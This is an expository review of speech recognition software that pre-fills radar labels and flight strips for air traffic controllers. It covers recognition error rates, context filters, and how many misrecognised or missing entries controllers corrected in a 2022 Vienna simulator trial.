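# Human confirmation of speech recognition in air traffic control and other safety-critical work: missed errors, automatic acceptance and forgotten inputs

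## How spoken clearances reach the radar label, and what the controller must check

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart mainly by talking to pilots over the radio. A controller tells a flight to descend to an altitude, turn to a heading or slow to a speed. Each instruction is called a clearance, or command. Speaking a clearance doesn't enter it in the computer, so controllers with electronic displays also enter it by hand. Automatic speech recognition can replace this manual entry. Software turns the controller's words into text, extracts the command and fills in the record, and the controller checks the result.

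Developers have tested this software in simulators with licensed controllers since the mid-2010s, and it gets most commands right. It is still unclear how often people catch a wrong entry, what happens to an entry that nobody touches, and whether controllers forget more or less once they no longer type the clearance themselves.

### One clearance, entered by hand

Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) give an example of an ordinary radio call in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*. A controller addresses an Air Serbia flight by its callsign, the name that identifies it on the radio, and tells it to "descend four thousand feet". The controller also gives the local air pressure, which the crew needs for the altimeter. The pilot answers that the flight is "going down four thousand", repeats the pressure, and then flies the descent. The pilot's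 answer is called the readback. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes it in the international standards for air traffic services, and European rules require the controller to listen to it for mistakes.

No computer has taken part so far. The controller now has to enter the 4,000 feet in the radar label, the block of text beside the aircraft on the screen. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) describes how Austrian controllers did this manually in one simulator trial. The label had nine clickable fields. To enter an altitude, the controller clicked on its field and entered the value in the drop-down menu that opened. The air pressure had no field in the label and needed no entry. About 12,600 of the trial's roughly 17,100 commands were of a kind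 that the label displays. Tower controllers do the same job on electronic flight strips, which replaced the paper strips that controllers once used to record each flight's clearances.

The controller can read this record on the label instead of having to remember what each aircraft is cleared to do, which helps when traffic is heavy. In the busier of the trial's two traffic scenarios, 42 aircraft arrived per hour. Monitoring tools can also compare an aircraft's actual path with its clearance, and prediction tools can calculate where it will go next, but only if the clearance is in the system. However, Ohneiser (2026) notes in *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* that regulations do not yet require controllers to enter every instruction, and that workload would rise if they did.

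Manual entry takes extra time because the controller must both speak each clearance and enter it with the mouse. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* reports that manual inputs take up to one third of controllers' working time. In *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more directly by having controllers in a simulator work on a side task whenever traffic allowed. The controllers needed an average of 347 seconds for the task when they maintained the labels by hand and 289 seconds when speech recognition helped. These averages are corrected for the order of the runs and exclude outliers.

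Other estimates of the saving vary widely. According to Ahrenhold and colleagues, speech recognition cut the time that eight controllers spent on clicking and maintaining labels to a third in a 2015 simulation of arrivals at Düsseldorf. *A mutual understanding*, a 2023 article by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports a reduction of over 50% in typed input for controllers who direct taxiing aircraft at Frankfurt. A year later DLR advertised a 30-fold reduction in manual inputs. These figures measure different things in different places, and a count of inputs leaves out the time a controller spends checking entries.

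### The same clearance with speech recognition

Ohneiser and colleagues describe the software as working in three steps. It first uses radar and other data to predict which callsigns and commands are likely to come next. A speech-to-text engine then transcribes the speech, and a third component extracts the callsign and the command from the transcript. For the Air Serbia flight, the output is a line such as "ASL7EL DESCEND 4000 ft", plus a second line for the pressure.

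In the Austrian trial, the value then appeared in purple in the label's altitude cell. The controller could reject it, correct it, or accept it by clicking a green check mark, which turned the value light green. If the controller did nothing, the software accepted the value after ten seconds, as though someone had checked it. Only the click is a confirmation, because automatic acceptance requires no action from the controller.

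The controller must check several parts of each entry. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues count a command as correctly recognised only if the callsign, the type of command, the value, the unit, any qualifier such as "left" or "right" and any condition are all correct. The controller can read most of these in the cell, but checking the callsign means noticing which aircraft's label has changed. If the software picks the wrong callsign, the controller may be looking at the right aircraft and see no change, while a purple value appears elsewhere on the screen. Some prototypes therefore highlight the aircraft whose callsign they have recognised. A single command can also change two cells. When the software recognised a heading, dashes replaced any waypoint it had recognised earlier for the same flight.

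The design requirements called for the output to arrive less than two seconds after the controller stops transmitting, which is about when the pilot begins to read back. The controller then has to check both the readback and the label against the clearance within the same few seconds, because a correct readback is no evidence that the label is right.

The tower version works similarly. In simulations by Ohneiser and colleagues, one controller handled three airports from a single position. The display highlighted the flight and showed each recognised command on its electronic strip, either as abbreviated text or as a symbol, such as a small engine for permission to start up. One of their sample transmissions contains a destination, a departure route, a transponder code, a start-up approval, an air pressure and a runway, but their list of relevant commands for it does not include the transponder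 code. That may well be deliberate, but to notice a missing item, the controller has to know which spoken items the software is supposed to record.

Checking the label can also reveal the controller's own mistakes. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues point out that a highlighted callsign lets controllers see when they have addressed one aircraft and are about to make the entry for another. Similarly, if a controller meant 4,000 feet but said 5,000, the software correctly puts 5,000 in the label, and the controller can notice the slip when checking the purple value.

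### Why the pilot is not affected, and when a pilot would be

In all of these designs, the pilot follows the controller's spoken instruction. If the software records "four thousand" as 5,000, the Air Serbia flight still descends to 4,000 feet as instructed, but its radar label is wrong. Any harm comes later, when a person or a monitoring tool relies on that label.

*The Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition into the Air Traffic Control System* (Karlsson, 1990), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, describes training simulators in which the recognised command moves the simulated aircraft directly and a synthetic voice reads it back. They were meant to replace the staff who play the pilots. A misrecognition changes what the aircraft does, which Karlsson thought tolerable because the trainee can treat it as a pilot's mistake and nobody gets hurt. In *Supporting Simulation Pilots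 by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2024) keep the human simulation pilots and give them the recognised commands, so that they can detect and correct errors before the aircraft responds.

The spoken instruction and the record could also stop being separate in real traffic. Controllers already send some less urgent instructions to the cockpit as text over a data link. If a recogniser composed those messages, its errors would reach the pilot. Karlsson also proposed transmitting a copy of the captured clearance to suitably equipped aircraft, as a backup or for processing on board. The crew might spot a discrepancy between the copy and what they heard, but they might also follow the wrong version. The trials of label filling did not send the recogniser's output to aircraft, so their results apply only to systems in which the voice remains the instruction.

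### Four ways an entry can end

Suppose the Air Serbia flight's previous clearance was 6,000 feet, and the controller now clears it to 4,000.

| How the entry ends | What the software displays | What the controller does | Altitude left in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,000 | Accepts it or leaves it alone | 4,000 |
| Wrong and unnoticed | 5,000 | Accepts it or leaves it alone | 5,000 |
| Missing and unnoticed | Nothing new | Nothing | 6,000 |
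| Corrected | 5,000, or nothing new | Enters 4,000 by hand | 4,000 |

The 5,000 is a misrecognition, meaning that the software produced a command that differs from the spoken one. A missed recognition occurs when the software produces nothing for a spoken command. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues call this a "rejection", which is easily confused with a controller rejecting a displayed value. A residual error is a wrong or missing entry that remains after the controller has had a chance to fix it.

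A missing entry may not leave a visible gap on the label. In the example, the label still shows a plausible altitude in the ordinary colour, but it is out of date. A correct entry does not prove that anyone checked it, because a value the controller ignored can look the same as one they verified carefully. Controllers who enter everything by hand also leave some values wrong or missing, so the rate of errors that remain after speech recognition and checking means little unless it is compared with the rate for manual entry.

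Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of human error that apply here. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. For example, the controller says "descend four thousand feet", no purple value appears, and the controller moves on to the next aircraft without entering the altitude. If there had been no software, the controller would have entered it routinely. A commission error is acting on incorrect output from the automation, such as clicking the check mark beside 5,000 after saying "four thousand".

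Automatic acceptance makes it harder to classify an error as omission or commission. A controller who lets the purple 5,000 stand for ten seconds has taken no action, so this is not strictly a commission error. It is not clearly an omission error either, because the software did display a value the controller could have reacted to. If the controller later plans another aircraft's descent around the false 5,000, that is a commission error, but it may come minutes after the value was easy to correct.

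### From early experiments to the present

According to Karlsson, research on speech recognition for air traffic control began in the mid-1970s at the US Naval Training Equipment Center. In 1979 Donald Connolly completed the first study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which compared spoken and keyboard data entry. He thought spoken entry deserved serious consideration but advised waiting for better performance before any major upgrade. MITRE, an American research organisation, later listed controller data entry among the promising uses of speech recognition but found the hardware inadequate. Even a recogniser that gets 95% of words right will, by Karlsson's calculation, get a whole ten-word sentence right only about 60% of the time.

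He already had this application in mind, and wrote that captured clearances could reduce the use of keyboards and trackballs and that a history of them could serve the controller as a memory aid. He also correctly expected training to adopt the technology before operations did. In 2020 DFS, the German air navigation service provider, said it had used speech recognition successfully in training for many years. For working control positions, it had two prototypes and a two-week simulation.

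DLR ran much of the European work from 2013. Its AcListant project produced the Düsseldorf results, and later projects extended the method to other airspace, to towers and to taxiing aircraft. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues write that the Austrian label-filling trial was part of a project that aimed for level 6 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity. Level 6 means a demonstration in a relevant environment, with industrial development still to be done. They wrote in November 2023 that industry had not yet deployed the technology in its air traffic management systems, partly because European law requires a safety assessment first.

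Military Aerospace's *DLR grants license for AI-based speech understanding to technology company EML* (2024) reports the first step towards a product: in late May 2024 the Heidelberg company EML Speech Technology took a licence for DLR's software. SESAR JU, the European partnership that funded much of the research, named the controllers of taxiing aircraft at Frankfurt as the first planned users. In June 2025 Ohneiser and colleagues still described the technology as "about to enter operations". Ohneiser's thesis, submitted in December 2024 and published in 2026, states that speech recognition and similar technologies "can hardly be found" at controller positions but are ready for operational use. Ohneiser is one of the developers, and readiness also has to be established at each site. A model trained on Vienna approach traffic recognised about 1% of the commands when Ohneiser and colleagues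 applied it to their tower simulations.

Vendors now sell software that fills in radar labels from speech. In August 2026, Rohde & Schwarz's *CERTIUM AI* product page offered label filling and flight strip maintenance as projects tailored to each customer, but named no site that uses them. In the largest recent announcement, on 1 December 2026, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs more than 100 facilities in the United States and abroad, said it would adopt an AI model that makes radio transcripts searchable. It plans to use the transcripts for investigations, quality reviews and training rather than to fill labels, and has given no start date (Ryan, 2026, *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*).

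None of these announcements identifies a control room where speech recognition enters clearances in the radar labels of live traffic. A provider may have introduced such a system without announcing it, and Frankfurt is the most likely place. The public evidence on how well controllers check the entries still comes from simulators.

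## How the recogniser makes errors and which ones look correct

The full radio call to the Air Serbia flight was "air serbia seven echo lima descend four thousand feet, QNH one zero one one". QNH is the code for the local air pressure, and the controller hesitated after saying it. The software has to find where the call starts and ends, turn it into words, extract two commands and attach both to the right aircraft. It can make an error at any of these steps. Later steps remove many of the errors, but mostly those a controller would have spotted easily.

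### From the sound to the command

In the Austrian trial, which simulated approach traffic at Vienna, the software could easily find each call by using the push-to-talk button that controllers hold down while speaking. Without that signal, the software has to look for silences, and the hesitation after "QNH" could split the call in two. The second piece would be "one zero one one", with no aircraft and no command. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues measured this problem in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, using 8,849 calls from a simulation of taxi traffic at Frankfurt. Their software wrongly split 2.9% of the calls. A repair rule rejoined two pieces if they were less than 2.5 seconds apart and did not name different aircraft. It fixed 219 of the 259 splits, and most of the failures were splits inside a callsign.

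The speech-to-text engine starts transcribing while the controller is still speaking and revises its words until the call ends. The next component searches the words for the parts of a command, such as a callsign, a command type and a value, and checks each command on its own. For example, an air pressure must have four digits, and a new radio frequency must be one that the sector uses. If a command fails its check, the software discards it and can use the same words for a different command. A final check compares all the commands in the call to find unlikely combinations, such as telling one flight to turn both left and right.

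Both components also use the list of callsigns predicted from radar data, which had 21 entries on average for Vienna.

### What the error rates count

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with another word, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words spoken. Ahrenhold and colleagues counted 118,816 spoken words in the Vienna trial, of which the software replaced 1,853 and dropped 1,324. It also inserted 535 words, so the word error rate was 3.1%.

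Controllers need correct commands more than correct words, so Helmke and colleagues use two other measures:

Command recognition rate = (TP + TN) / TA

Command error rate = FP / TA

TA is the total number of commands in a reference list made by people. TP counts the commands that the software extracted with every part correct. FP counts the extracted commands that had any part wrong or that nobody gave. TN counts the times the software extracted nothing when there was nothing to extract. The remaining commands are missed recognitions. Because commands that nobody gave count as errors, the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

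The Air Serbia call, which has 14 words and two commands, shows how far these measures can diverge. If the software drops "feet", the word error rate is 1/14, or 7%, but both commands can still be right. Writing "five" instead of "four" gives the same word error rate but makes one command wrong. A wrong digit in the callsign could make both commands wrong, unless the software can correct it using the callsign list.

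If each of the nine words in the callsign and descent instruction independently had a 3.1% chance of being wrong, all nine would be right only about 75% of the time. The Vienna software did much better, recognising 92.1% of full commands correctly, getting 2.8% wrong and missing about 5%. Some word errors fell on words that did not matter, and the callsign list repaired others. Errors were also concentrated in some controllers' speech, with word error rates ranging from 0.7% to 8.2% across controllers. When Ahrenhold and colleagues gave the software a perfect transcript, it extracted 99.1% of the commands correctly, so most of the failures were due to wrong words.

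These averages hide differences that affect checking. A controller whose speech the software transcribes badly has many more errors to catch than a colleague whose speech it transcribes well. The word error rate was also slightly higher in heavy traffic (3.3%), when controllers have less time to check, than in medium traffic (2.9%). Some errors came from software bugs rather than speech. Counting only the parts that matter for the label, 2.4% of commands were wrong during the trial, and fixing some obvious bugs afterwards reduced this to 1.7%.

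### Which words went wrong

Most of the words with the largest number of errors were digits, which carry the altitudes, headings and speeds.

| Word | Times spoken | Spoken but replaced or dropped | Transcribed but not spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 8,841 | 103 | 352 |
| four | 5,804 | 263 | 113 |
| eight | 5,422 | 299 | 115 |
| three | 5,624 | 35 | 82 |

The software added "two" far more often than it lost it. According to Ahrenhold and colleagues, "to" was involved in more than a third of the problems with "two". The software lost "four" more often than it added it, usually by replacing it with another word. They don't list the replacements, but "for" is an obvious candidate. In most errors with "eight", the software dropped the word without replacing it, which happened 200 times.

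The flight is at 6,000 feet. Suppose the controller had said "descend to four thousand feet" and the software had written "descend two four thousand feet". A check against the flight's radar altitude could reject a descent to 24,000 feet. If the software had written "five" for "four", the same check would let the error through, because a descent from 6,000 to 5,000 feet is an ordinary instruction.

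### What the callsign list and the plausibility checks remove

Ahrenhold and colleagues also ran the Vienna recordings without the callsign list. The command recognition rate fell from 92.1% to 66.9%, and the command error rate rose from 2.8% to 22.1%. Better transcription alone would not have fixed this, because people shorten callsigns. Even with a perfect transcript, the software identified only 81.6% of callsigns without the list. For example, "serbia echo lima" cannot be matched to ASL7EL without information about which flights are nearby.

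The list also changes which errors remain. Without it, the software got 20.9% of callsigns wrong, so wrong callsigns probably account for nearly all of the 22.1% of commands it got wrong. With the list, the callsign error rate was 0.6% and the command error rate was 2.8%. Most of the remaining wrong commands therefore had the right aircraft but an error elsewhere, such as in the value. Many of the errors that disappeared would have been harmless, since a callsign that is not in the airspace has no label to fill.

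Context can also create a convincing error. Helmke and colleagues describe a call to "lufthansa four four six" that the software transcribed as "lufthansa four five six". No such flight was on the list, but DLH446 and DLH457 were, each one digit away from the transcript. The software assigned the command to DLH457, the wrong aircraft, because the controller had spoken to it five seconds earlier.

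An earlier system for Düsseldorf used more context than a list of callsigns. *AcListant with Continuous Learning* (Rataj, Helmke and Ohneiser, 2019) describes how the system worked out which commands were likely by using an arrival manager, a planning tool that predicts the order and paths of arriving aircraft. A plausibility checker then rejected commands that did not fit the situation. The results below come from about 4,000 commands in 23 simulation runs at Düsseldorf and from the Vienna recordings.

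| Setting | Command recognition rate | Command error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, no context | 84.0% | 19.7% |
| Düsseldorf, with predicted commands | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| Düsseldorf, with predictions and checker | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| Vienna, no callsign list | 66.9% | 22.1% |
| Vienna, with callsign list | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The predictions improved both rates, but the checker improved one and worsened the other. For every 100 commands, it removed about five wrong ones and about five correct ones.

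The Düsseldorf system also compared doubtful commands with the aircraft's later movement. If it had recognised a descent command and the aircraft did not descend within a set time, it rejected the command. This check would not catch the false 5,000 feet on the Air Serbia label, at least not at first, because the aircraft does start to descend. The mismatch appears only when the aircraft descends below 5,000 feet.

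All of these filters remove output that does not fit the traffic, so the remaining errors should tend to be believable values for real aircraft. A controller who only glances at the label to see whether it looks reasonable would accept them. This is an inference from how the filters work, as none of the studies discussed here sorted misrecognitions by plausibility or measured how often controllers noticed each kind. Plausibility may also matter less than this suggests, because a controller who said "four thousand" a few seconds ago can compare the label with that memory, and 5,000 is then just as wrong as 24,000. A plausible error is harder to notice mainly when the controller has stopped making that comparison, or when the value appears on an aircraft they are not looking at.

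### Showing nothing or showing something wrong

The software gives each command a plausibility value between 0 and 1, and developers can hide everything below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold hides more wrong commands but also more correct ones, which the controller then has to enter by hand. (Designers could also show the doubtful values and mark them as doubtful.)

Helmke and colleagues compared thresholds using a score that combines precision (P), the share of extracted commands that are right, with recall (R), which falls as the software misses more commands:

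F = (1 + α²) × P × R / (α² × P + R)

α was set to 0.5 to give precision more weight, because most of the participating controllers cared more about low error rates. The best thresholds were between 0.4 and 0.6 for full commands and between 0.7 and 0.8 for callsigns, except at Frankfurt, where the best callsign threshold was 0.95.

This score leaves out how well controllers check. Let p be the probability that a command is right, W the harm from showing a wrong command on the label, and M the harm from hiding a command so that the controller has to enter it by hand. Ignoring the time spent checking correct entries, the software should show the command when (1 − p) × W is less than M. If W is five times M, the threshold for p is 0.8. The threshold should be higher if controllers overlook many wrong entries, because that increases W, and lower if they fail to notice missing entries, because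 that increases M. The right setting therefore depends on how often controllers notice each kind of error, which recogniser tests do not measure.

Controllers have differed on whether they prefer missed commands or wrong ones. Rataj and colleagues report that controllers from several European countries would rather type in a missed command than have to find and correct a wrong one. *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position* (García, Albarrán and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite preference from a Spanish exercise. Two controllers worked en-route traffic around Madrid in six simulation runs, four of them with speech recognition. The software only drew a flashing white circle around an aircraft when someone said its callsign on the radio, and did not fill in labels.

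The Spanish developers preferred no circle to a wrong one, so their software marked an aircraft only if it had transcribed the complete callsign and found exactly that callsign on the list of flights. It detected 721 of the 859 callsigns that controllers spoke (84%) and 457 of the 687 that pilots spoke (67%), and it never marked a wrong aircraft. In recordings of real traffic it detected 127 of 143 callsigns from controllers but only 77 of 158 from pilots, again without marking a wrong aircraft. When the transcript lacked the airline's name, the software sometimes assembled a false callsign from nearby letters and numbers, but the strict match kept these off the screen because they were not on the flight list.

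The Vienna software also accepted shortened callsigns. It recognised 97.8% of full and shortened callsigns combined and got 0.6% wrong. At that rate, about six of the 1,002 controller callsigns in the two Spanish tests would have been wrong instead of none. The Spanish controllers would probably have accepted this trade-off, since they said they could not fully rely on the tool as it was and wanted more callsigns recognised, even if the software sometimes marked the wrong aircraft.

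Two people is a very small sample, but the difference in preference makes sense. A wrong circle disappears after five seconds, whereas a wrong altitude stays in the label, where other tools may use it. The preference for extra recognitions should be tested before it is applied to label filling. García and colleagues expect label filling to need shortened callsigns, and say the trade-off with false recognitions still needs investigation.

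### Accuracy on real radio traffic

Recent research mostly adapts large speech models, trained on general audio, to air traffic control. On public recordings of real traffic, these models still get about one word in six wrong. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) combined a speech recogniser with a language model and reported a word error rate of 16.7% on Czech recordings of pilots and controllers. The same type of model had an error rate of 1.2% on clean speech from simulated control sessions. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser that others had adapted to air traffic control. Its word error rate was 14.9% on recordings from several airports and 20.0% on a set from the same Czech collection. *ASTRA* (2026) cites rates of 16.7% on real recordings and 1.2% on simulated ones for an earlier adaptation of Whisper.

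Training a recogniser on local recordings can greatly reduce its word errors. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (Park and Yang, 2026), unadapted Whisper had a word error rate of 66.8% on tower radio at Daytona Beach. Training on 673 local transmissions reduced it to 26.1%. Adding synthetic speech reduced it further to 21.9%, but the number of fully correct callsigns fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. Although a difference of three callsigns could be chance, the result shows that a better transcript doesn't guarantee better commands.

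Chung's model also made errors when extracting callsigns, commands and values from written transcripts. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for callsigns but only 0.67 each for commands and values, and it got everything right in 21 of 56 samples. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent labelling in the test data, such as whether "at" is part of the value in "at one four knots".

Label-filling software has an easier task than the recognisers in these public tests, because it can take the controller's voice directly from the headset and can be tuned to one site. Using recordings from operations rooms in 2020, Helmke and colleagues reported word error rates of 1.8% for London-area controllers and 3.1% for Icelandic en-route controllers, compared with 4.6% and 6.2% for the pilots. The rate for the London controllers was lower than the one from the Vienna simulator.

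Extracting the commands was harder in real traffic, though. Even from perfect transcripts, the software recognised only about 92% of the London and Icelandic controllers' commands, compared with 99.1% in the Vienna simulation. The share of words that were not part of any command the software could extract was also higher, at 10% in London and 21% in Iceland, compared with 3% in the simulation. Controllers who use label filling in live traffic may therefore have more errors to catch than the simulator trials suggest, even if the software transcribes their words equally well.

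## The Vienna approach trial: what controllers corrected and what they left

In the 2022 Vienna trial, controllers fixed only about half of the speech recognition software's errors. According to Ahrenhold and colleagues, the trial was the first to count wrong and missing label entries both with and without speech recognition. When the software filled in the labels, errors amounted to 3.4% of the commands after controllers had a chance to check them, compared with 11.7% when controllers entered everything by hand. However, nearly half of the errors in the manual runs were missing headings, which these controllers don't normally have to enter.

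### Twelve controllers, one day each

The trial ran from 14 September to 3 November 2022 in DLR's simulator in Braunschweig. The twelve controllers worked for Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service provider, and had between one and 20 years of experience. Each controller worked alone, guiding all arrivals to one Vienna runway, while up to five people in another room played the pilots. In heavy traffic, the controller and pilots together occupied the radio frequency 70% of the time, and some controllers said they had more traffic than they were used to handling alone. There were no departures, weather restrictions or emergencies.

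Each controller came for one day. After a training run with 20 arrivals an hour, they did four 35-minute runs, alternating between 30 and 42 arrivals an hour. They had speech recognition in two runs, either the first and last or the middle two, so everyone worked at both traffic levels with and without it. This gave 14 hours of simulation with speech recognition and 14 without.

Practice made a large difference. In medium traffic, controllers rated the effort they needed at 5.50 out of 10 on average in their first run and 3.42 in their second. Varying whether controllers used the software in their first or second run should have cancelled this out, but a failed run left seven who had started with the software and five who had started without it. Ahrenhold and colleagues therefore subtracted half of the 2.08-point difference from every first-run score and added half to every second-run score.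 This raised the software's estimated benefit on the effort rating from 0.58 to 0.93 points, still less than half the effect of practice. They corrected the error counts in the same way, but no count changed by more than 1.3.

Their significance tests are one-sided, meaning they check for a difference in only one direction. A conventional two-sided test would double the p-values given below.

### How the developers worked out what the labels should have shown

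To count errors, the developers needed to know the correct content of every label cell at every moment. They did not think an observer could track this by listening, since people who hear a recording only once can get 4% to 11% of the words wrong.

The developers logged every mouse click that changed a cell during the runs. Afterwards, people transcribed everything the controllers had said and wrote down the commands in each call. The developers then replayed these manually written commands through the software that fills in the labels, as if a perfect recogniser had produced them. This gave them the correct content of each cell for each aircraft throughout the run, and a program compared it with the actual content. If they found a mistake in the manually written commands, they could correct it and repeat the comparison.

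For the Air Serbia flight, the replay puts 4,000 in the altitude cell at the time of the call. If the real label still showed 6,000, the comparison counts a missing entry. If it showed 5,000, the original count has two errors, because the 4,000 is missing and the label has a 5,000 that the controller never said.

One weakness of this method is that the replay follows the label software's own rules about which commands belong in which cells, so its expected entries can include some that a controller has good reason not to make. The developers found several such cases when they looked at the results.

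### The errors that remained

The controllers gave 6,317 commands that belonged in a label cell in the manual runs and 6,384 in the runs with speech recognition. The table shows the original error count. The last two columns give missing and added entries combined, as a percentage of the commands for that cell.

| Label cell | Missing, manual | Added, manual | Missing, with software | Added, with software | Error rate, manual | Error rate, with software |
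|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 62 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Speed | 70 | 35 | 17 | 3 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Heading | 351 | 8 | 30 | 11 | 38.4% | 4.6% |
| Waypoint | 29 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Transition (arrival route) | 89 | 12 | 23 | 1 | 33.6% | 8.3% |
| Descent rate | 13 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 27.0% | 10.9% |
| Approach clearance or frequency change | 14 | 15 | 34 | 15 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
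| Total | 628 | 108 | 147 | 72 | 11.7% | 3.4% |

Manual runs ended with about 31 errors on average, compared with about nine for runs with the software, or one every four minutes. The difference in total errors is far too large to be due to chance.

The software mainly reduced missing entries, which fell by 77%. Added entries fell by only a third, and almost all of that reduction was in the speed cell. Across the other cells, controllers left 73 added entries by hand and 69 with the software. This makes sense, since software that processes every call doesn't rely on a controller remembering to make an entry, but it sometimes enters the wrong thing.

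The software most clearly improved speed entries. Controllers missed or mistyped 70 speeds in the manual runs, while only 17 were missing in the runs with the software. Ahrenhold and colleagues found no systematic reason for the manual errors and attributed them to workload. The software brought no overall improvement for waypoints, because it reduced missing entries but increased added ones.

Approach clearances and frequency changes were worse with the software (p = 2.9%). These entries appeared in the fourth line of the label, which was visible only while the mouse pointer was over it. A controller who enters the value by hand has to open that line anyway. With the software, the controller has to remember to open it to check, and can't see at a glance that an entry is missing. The developers say they expected this result because of how they set up the experiment.

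The published totals for the manual runs differ slightly. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report 617 errors in 6,320 commands and call this 11.6%, but it is 9.8%. The percentage is probably right and the count wrong, because the 736 errors in the table are 11.6% of 6,320 (and 11.7% of the exact total, 6,317). The 617 is close to the 628 missing entries, so it may come from an earlier count that left out added entries. Ahrenhold and colleagues also give 145 added entries in their text but 108 in their table. None of these discrepancies would reverse the result.

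### Does the software make the labels safer?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude from these figures that speech recognition increases safety when the controller and the software work as a team. The size of the improvement depends on which missing entries count as mistakes.

The trial required controllers to enter every clearance that had a cell, which their usual system in Vienna does not require. The omissions were clearest for headings. In the manual runs, controllers spoke 936 headings but entered only 572. Ahrenhold and colleagues explain that Austro Control's controllers do not consider transitions important and do not enter them at work, and that the same applies to the headings they left out.

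The developers later revised the count to fit Vienna practice better. They stopped expecting a heading entry when the controller gave the heading together with a clearance for the instrument landing system, the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. This change alone removed about 240 missing headings from the count for the manual runs. They also ignored missing entries of 2,600 feet, the altitude at which aircraft join the final approach, because controllers did not say it after giving the landing system clearance. Finally, they stopped counting a wrong value as both missing and added. The revised count was 445 errors in the manual runs and 198 in the runs with the software.

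| Entries counted | Manual | With software |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, original count | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Original count without headings | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| All cells, revised count | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Revised count without headings and transitions | 4.6% | 2.9% |

The labels are more accurate with the software on every count, but the ratio shrinks from 3.4 to 1.6. The larger ratio is relevant for a monitoring tool that needs every clearance, because the software records headings that controllers would otherwise leave out. That ratio is misleading as a measure of human error, because many of the "errors" in the manual runs were entries the controllers saw no reason to make.

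The unfamiliar interface probably also made the manual runs look worse. Controllers complained about the number of clicks it required, among other differences from their usual system. They entered more than 5,000 values through its menus in the manual runs and only 126 in the others, so any awkwardness in the menus mostly affected the manual runs. An experienced controller using the real Vienna system might make fewer mistakes than these runs suggest.

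All of these figures measure the accuracy of the labels. They don't measure whether an inaccurate label endangers an aircraft, which the developers addressed in a hazard analysis.

### How many errors the controllers caught

The software filled in 92.5% of the 6,384 commands correctly, leaving about 480 to correct. At the end, 219 errors remained, so the controllers seem to have fixed about 260, or 54%. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues also say that controllers corrected half.

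The software missed about 5.1% of commands and got 2.4% wrong, or roughly 330 missed and 150 wrong. Since 147 missing and 72 added entries remained, the same calculation suggests that controllers fixed about 55% of the missed commands and 53% of the wrong ones. The categories don't match exactly, because a command placed on the wrong aircraft leaves one label with a missing entry and another with an added one. But these figures give no sign that controllers are much better at spotting a wrong value than at noticing a missing one.

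The click log doesn't fit these estimates. In the runs with the software, controllers made only 126 clicks that changed a value, less than half of what 260 corrections would need. The next table compares the clicks in each cell with the estimated number of failed recognitions, based on the recognition rates that Ahrenhold and colleagues give for each command type.

| Label cell | Failed recognitions (estimate) | Clicks that changed a value | Errors left |
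|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 99 | 28 | 35 |
| Speed | 130 | 34 | 20 |
| Heading | 54 | 7 | 41 |
| Waypoint | 79 | 20 | 43 |
| Transition | 35 | 7 | 24 |
| Descent rate | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Approach clearance or frequency change | 110 | 19 | 49 |
| Total | about 520 | 126 | 219 |

The mismatch is largest for speed. The software failed on about 130 speed commands and only 20 errors remained, yet controllers changed a speed only 34 times. Some failures may have needed no correction. Controllers sometimes repeated a clearance because a pilot had not answered or had asked to hear it again, and the software could get it right the second time. If it had already got the clearance right the first time, missing the repetition did no harm. The click count also leaves out clicks that cleared a value. If the recognition rates for each cell include qualifiers such as "or greater", a command could count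 as failed even though the number in the cell was right. Ahrenhold and colleagues do not explain the gap.

A more pessimistic estimate assumes that each of the 126 clicks fixed one error and that nothing else fixed any. The labels would then have started with 345 errors, of which controllers fixed 37%. The true share is probably between this and the 54% above. Without any corrections, the software would have left errors in roughly 5% to 8% of entries, about the same as manual entry on the revised count. So on that count, most of the software's advantage over manual entry depends on controllers correcting its errors.

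Controllers changed more speeds than they left wrong, but they changed only seven headings and left 41 wrong. The pattern was similar for transitions. Controllers often left the heading and transition cells empty in the manual runs, so they may have noticed some of these errors and not bothered to fix them. The trial can't separate unnoticed errors from ignored ones because nobody recorded where the controllers were looking. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to check whether controllers have looked at an entry.

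Wrong callsigns particularly frustrated controllers. In written feedback, they named incorrect inputs as one cause of high workload, especially when the software had picked the wrong aircraft. Such an error takes more work to repair because the controller has to remove the value from one label and enter it in another.

The published error counts also don't separate wrong values that controllers accepted by clicking the check mark from those that the software accepted after ten seconds. At most 72 of the remaining errors could have been values accepted by mistake, because the other 147 were missing entries. Neither Ahrenhold and colleagues nor Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report how many values were accepted in each way.

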